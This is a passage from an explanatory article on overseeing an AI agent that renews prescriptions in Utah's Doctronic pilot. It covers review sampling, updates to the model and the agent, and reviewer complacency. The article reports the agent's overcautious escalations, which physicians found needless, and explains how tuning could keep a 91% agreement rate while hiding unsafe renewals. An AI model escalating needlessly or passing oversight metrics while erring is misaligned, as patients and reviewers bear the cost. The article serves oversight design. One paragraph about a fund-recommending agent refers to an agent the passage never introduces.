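According to TechTarget, physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate "based on the AI's gathered information". If the agent failed to ask about a dizzy spell, the physician might notice the missing question but wouldn't know the patient's answer.

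The agent's records are limited too. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, so it would probably show that the woman on lisinopril also takes spironolactone. But according to the office's memo, it doesn't reliably contain laboratory values, blood pressure trends, new diagnoses or notes from recent visits. The agent and the reviewer might both be unable to see that her potassium was already high, and so could agree on the wrong decision.

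According to the memo, missing information matters most for long-term conditions, which the pilot mainly covers, but requiring full records would exclude many of the people the pilot might help, since an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free video appointment, and note the reasons when they decline.

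The memo argues in part that the riskiest drugs are already off the list, which it describes as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That description seems inconsistent with the inclusion of lisinopril, for which doctors usually check potassium and kidney function from time to time. The memo itself proposes requiring blood tests for chlorthalidone, a diuretic, and for three drugs that prevent clots, all of which were on the list.

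An auditor can avoid the problem by giving reviewers more information than the agent had. For 50 randomly chosen renewals, the auditor could ask patients for permission to fetch their full records, then have a physician use them to decide each renewal again. If the extra records change the decision in five cases, the agent is missing information it needs, and ordinary reviews would not have revealed this, however many were done.

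### Who reviews the reviewers

The five-month figures come from Doctronic's own physicians, and Doctronic also supplied the risk ratings for the disagreements. The physicians know the system well, and their employer would suffer if the agent harmed someone. But the company also wants the pilot to advance, and a physician who objects to many renewals slows it down.

Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. "Mostly they're accepting the company's word on good faith", he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). The state has since begun an independent evaluation and arranged for a third party to validate the company's data. Validation can confirm that Doctronic's physicians agreed in 91% of cases, but outside clinicians would have to review the cases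 again to determine whether the physicians were right to agree.

An independent reviewer also has to choose the cases. Under the agreement, Doctronic sends the state a monthly report with excerpts from a random sample. It would be safer for the state to draw the sample itself from the full list of requests, including those that patients abandoned. This is feasible because the agreement requires the company to log every decision point and keep it available for review.

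According to the agreement, the company's own LLM judge also reviews every patient interaction. The judge could flag suspicious cases for physicians, but the state would first need to know how often it misses errors that physicians catch.

Legal responsibility gives reviewers another reason to be careful. The FAQ says that a licensed physician's name is on every renewal and that licensing standards are "untouched". But in the agreement, the state's licensing division promises not to enforce several conduct rules against a physician who is merely the named prescriber, relies on the agent and has no direct contact with the patient. Patients can still sue. The promise probably matters most in the later phases, when a prescription can go out under the name of a physician who hasn't read it.

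### Whether to suspend the pilot

On April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the program immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, which also complained that the board had heard about the agreement only afterwards. They argued that a renewal is a new clinical decision, because doses may need adjusting and new side effects or interactions may have appeared. Alan Smith, the board's chair, speaking only for himself, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he often finds a patient's situation has changed after six months. He singled out blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a bleeding ulcer.

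In a letter to the board's chair, the American College of Physicians pointed out that a refill request can be a chance to spot a worsening condition, and opposed letting an AI approve renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time.

The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Officials said that a physician was still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They also said that medical specialists had vetted the plan before launch, and they invited the board to review the data with them.

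The reply is a good answer for phase one, but the board was mainly worried about what comes next. Stopping a pilot in which a doctor approves everything would have prevented little harm and ended the collection of evidence. It is harder to decide what evidence should be enough to let the agent act before a doctor approves, and the published agreement gives no numerical threshold for that.

The state conceded more than its letter suggests. It set up a working group with the board and removed two drugs from those the agent could renew: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, which is in some headache medicines. The May memo also proposed that the agent ask patients on three anti-clotting drugs about bleeding, new medicines and planned procedures before each renewal, and send anyone who answers yes to a physician. These changes came from clinicians who knew what to look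 for, and an agreement rate of 91% would not have shown the need for them.

Michelle Mello of Stanford made two other criticisms in JAMA Health Forum, according to TechTarget. She found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if an error injures a patient, and warned that vendors may later make significant changes to a tool without the scrutiny it got at the start. The office proposed deleting a clause in Doctronic's terms of service saying the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". Mello is also on the state's list of healthcare AI advisers.

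Supporters can fairly reply that delay can also harm patients, who may stop taking their medicine if they can't get a renewal. The pilot has not yet been shown to reduce this harm. After three months, the office had only anecdotal evidence of benefits, such as round-the-clock service and help in several languages, and had left most of the measurements for later phases.

### Stricter terms for newer pilots

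By October 2026, other companies had joined Utah's program, as had two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Doctronic's initial term was due to end that month, and it needed a decision from the office to continue.

Some newer pilots let an agent diagnose and treat a narrow set of conditions, such as mild acne. The office's FAQ describes much stricter review for these than Doctronic's original agreement required:

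| | Doctronic's original agreement | Newer diagnosis and treatment pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Review before issue | One physician | Two independent physicians |
| Requirement for lighter review | 250 patients, no pass mark | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops, over hundreds of cases |
| Long-term sample | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month, plus every reported adverse event or clinical disagreement |
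| After a severe adverse event | Report it to the office | Report it within 24 hours and return to full physician review |

A hard stop is a rule that must block the agent, for example if the patient is pregnant. Requiring that no hard stops be missed is probably more useful than requiring 95% agreement. In 250 cases, 95% agreement allows 12 disagreements, and one about a moisturiser counts the same as one about a drug that can harm a fetus.

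A broker could phase in the agent that recommends funds in a similar way. At first, an adviser would approve every recommendation. The broker would treat retirees as a separate group and relax the review of their recommendations only on evidence from that group. Bad advice can take years to show up as a loss, so a first year without problems would be very weak evidence that the advice is good. The broker would have to check the log for earlier signs of bad advice, such as a growing share of clients ending up in a sister company's funds.

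### When the agent changes

Evidence from phase one describes the version of the agent that physicians reviewed. Under the agreement, the system is expected to keep changing through feedback from clinical outcomes and regular updates to its safety settings, but a changed agent doesn't have to return to an earlier phase.

Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians found many escalations overly cautious. The state welcomed the caution and said it was in no rush to reduce it. Tuning might well be good for patients, but the agreement rate is a poor measure of whether it is.

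Suppose that, on the same 1,000 requests, tuning lets the agent renew all 87 of the needlessly escalated cases, but also ten of the 193 that needed a physician. The agent now recommends 817 renewals, and the first physicians agree with 655 + 87 = 742 of them. The agreement rate is still 91%, even though ten more patients in every 1,000 are getting renewals that a physician should have considered first. A reviewer who reran the old escalations through the new version would find those ten.

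How much to repeat should depend on what has changed. Here is one reasonable scheme:

| Change | Review before relying on the new version |
|---|---|
| New wording in messages to patients | A comprehension test with patients |
| Looser rules for escalation | Rerun past escalations, and have a physician read every case the agent would now renew |
| A new drug or group of drugs | Full review before issue for that group |
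| Access to a new source of records | Full review of cases where the new records affect the decision |
| A different language model | Return to phase one |

A change of language model should be treated most strictly because it can alter all of the agent's behaviour at once, including which questions it asks. Clean cases from the old model shouldn't count towards the 3/n rule for the new one. Rerunning stored cases against a fixed rubric, as Shah and colleagues did, is still a cheap first test. But stored cases contain the answers to the old agent's questions, so they can't show whether the new agent would have asked about the dizzy spell.

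A clinic can also run the new version alongside the old one. The old agent keeps acting, the new one only records what it would have done, and physicians read the cases where the two differ. They should also read a random sample of the cases where the two agree, because otherwise they will miss any error that both versions make.

Frequent updates can make phased review impossible. A clinic with 100 renewals a month needs two and a half months to reach the 250 required to finish phase one. If its vendor replaces the model every two months, the agent will never leave that phase. Before signing a contract, the clinic should ask how long it can keep using a version of the model and how much notice it will get before a change.

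### What should trigger more review

After even one serious error, physicians should immediately go back to reviewing all similar cases. If the agent renews a blood thinner for a patient with a bleeding ulcer, a physician should review every blood thinner renewal before the agent issues it, until someone has found the cause and searched the logs for similar errors. There is less reason to require this review for hay fever tablets.

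Other warnings are statistical, and setting their thresholds in advance helps. Suppose pharmacists normally question 10 of a clinic group's 1,000 monthly renewals. Questioning 14 in a month could easily be chance, but 20 or more would happen by chance only about once in 300 months, so it should prompt a larger sample.

An improvement with no obvious cause is also worth investigating. If escalations fall from 28% to 15% while the patients and drugs stay the same, the agent may be missing problems it used to catch. Pharmacists might ask fewer questions because the renewals are better, or because they are busy and have come to trust the label that marks a prescription as the agent's work.

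Deliberate misuse needs separate tests, since ordinary cases rarely include it. An outside team that attacked Doctronic's system found potential weaknesses. The office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely, and that hard stops prevented the agent from dispensing controlled substances. Those attacks should be repeated after a major update.

### Reviewers who approve almost everything

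Doctronic's first reviewers questioned about one in 11 of the renewals the agent recommended, so they were regularly reminded that it could be wrong. A better agent would give reviewers fewer reminders. If one renewal in 1,000 has a serious error, a physician who reads 50 a day will see a serious error about once every 20 working days. After a thousand sound renewals she could easily start skimming, and no one could tell from her approvals whether she was still reading carefully.

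Planting errors is the most direct way to test whether reviewers catch them. The evaluator takes old cases, adds a fault to each, such as a missing interaction check or a misquoted blood pressure, and mixes them into the queue at a rate of about one in 50, so the physician sees roughly one a day. If reviewers catch 21 of 30, their catch rate is about 70%, which raises the 3/n limit for 250 clean reviews from 1.2% to 1.7%. When physicians review the agent's output before it is issued, the planted cases must belong to test patients so that a missed error can't reach a pharmacy.

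Reviewers should know that the queue contains planted cases, but not which ones. This is fairer to them and gives them a reason to keep looking. The planted faults should also vary, or reviewers will learn to spot the one the evaluator usually plants.

The time spent on each case is a cruder sign of careful review. A physician who approves a long medication history in ten seconds can't have read it, but a slow review isn't necessarily careful. A target of five minutes per case would mostly lead reviewers to keep cases open longer without reading them more closely.

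An audit can also measure how much the agent's recommendation influences the physician. For a random share of cases, the software could hide the recommendation until the physician has recorded a decision. If physicians want more information in 15% of those cases but only 9% of the others, the recommendation is probably leading them to approve renewals they would otherwise have questioned. Detecting this difference takes about 470 cases in each group, so a small clinic would need to pool its results with those of other clinics that use the same agent.
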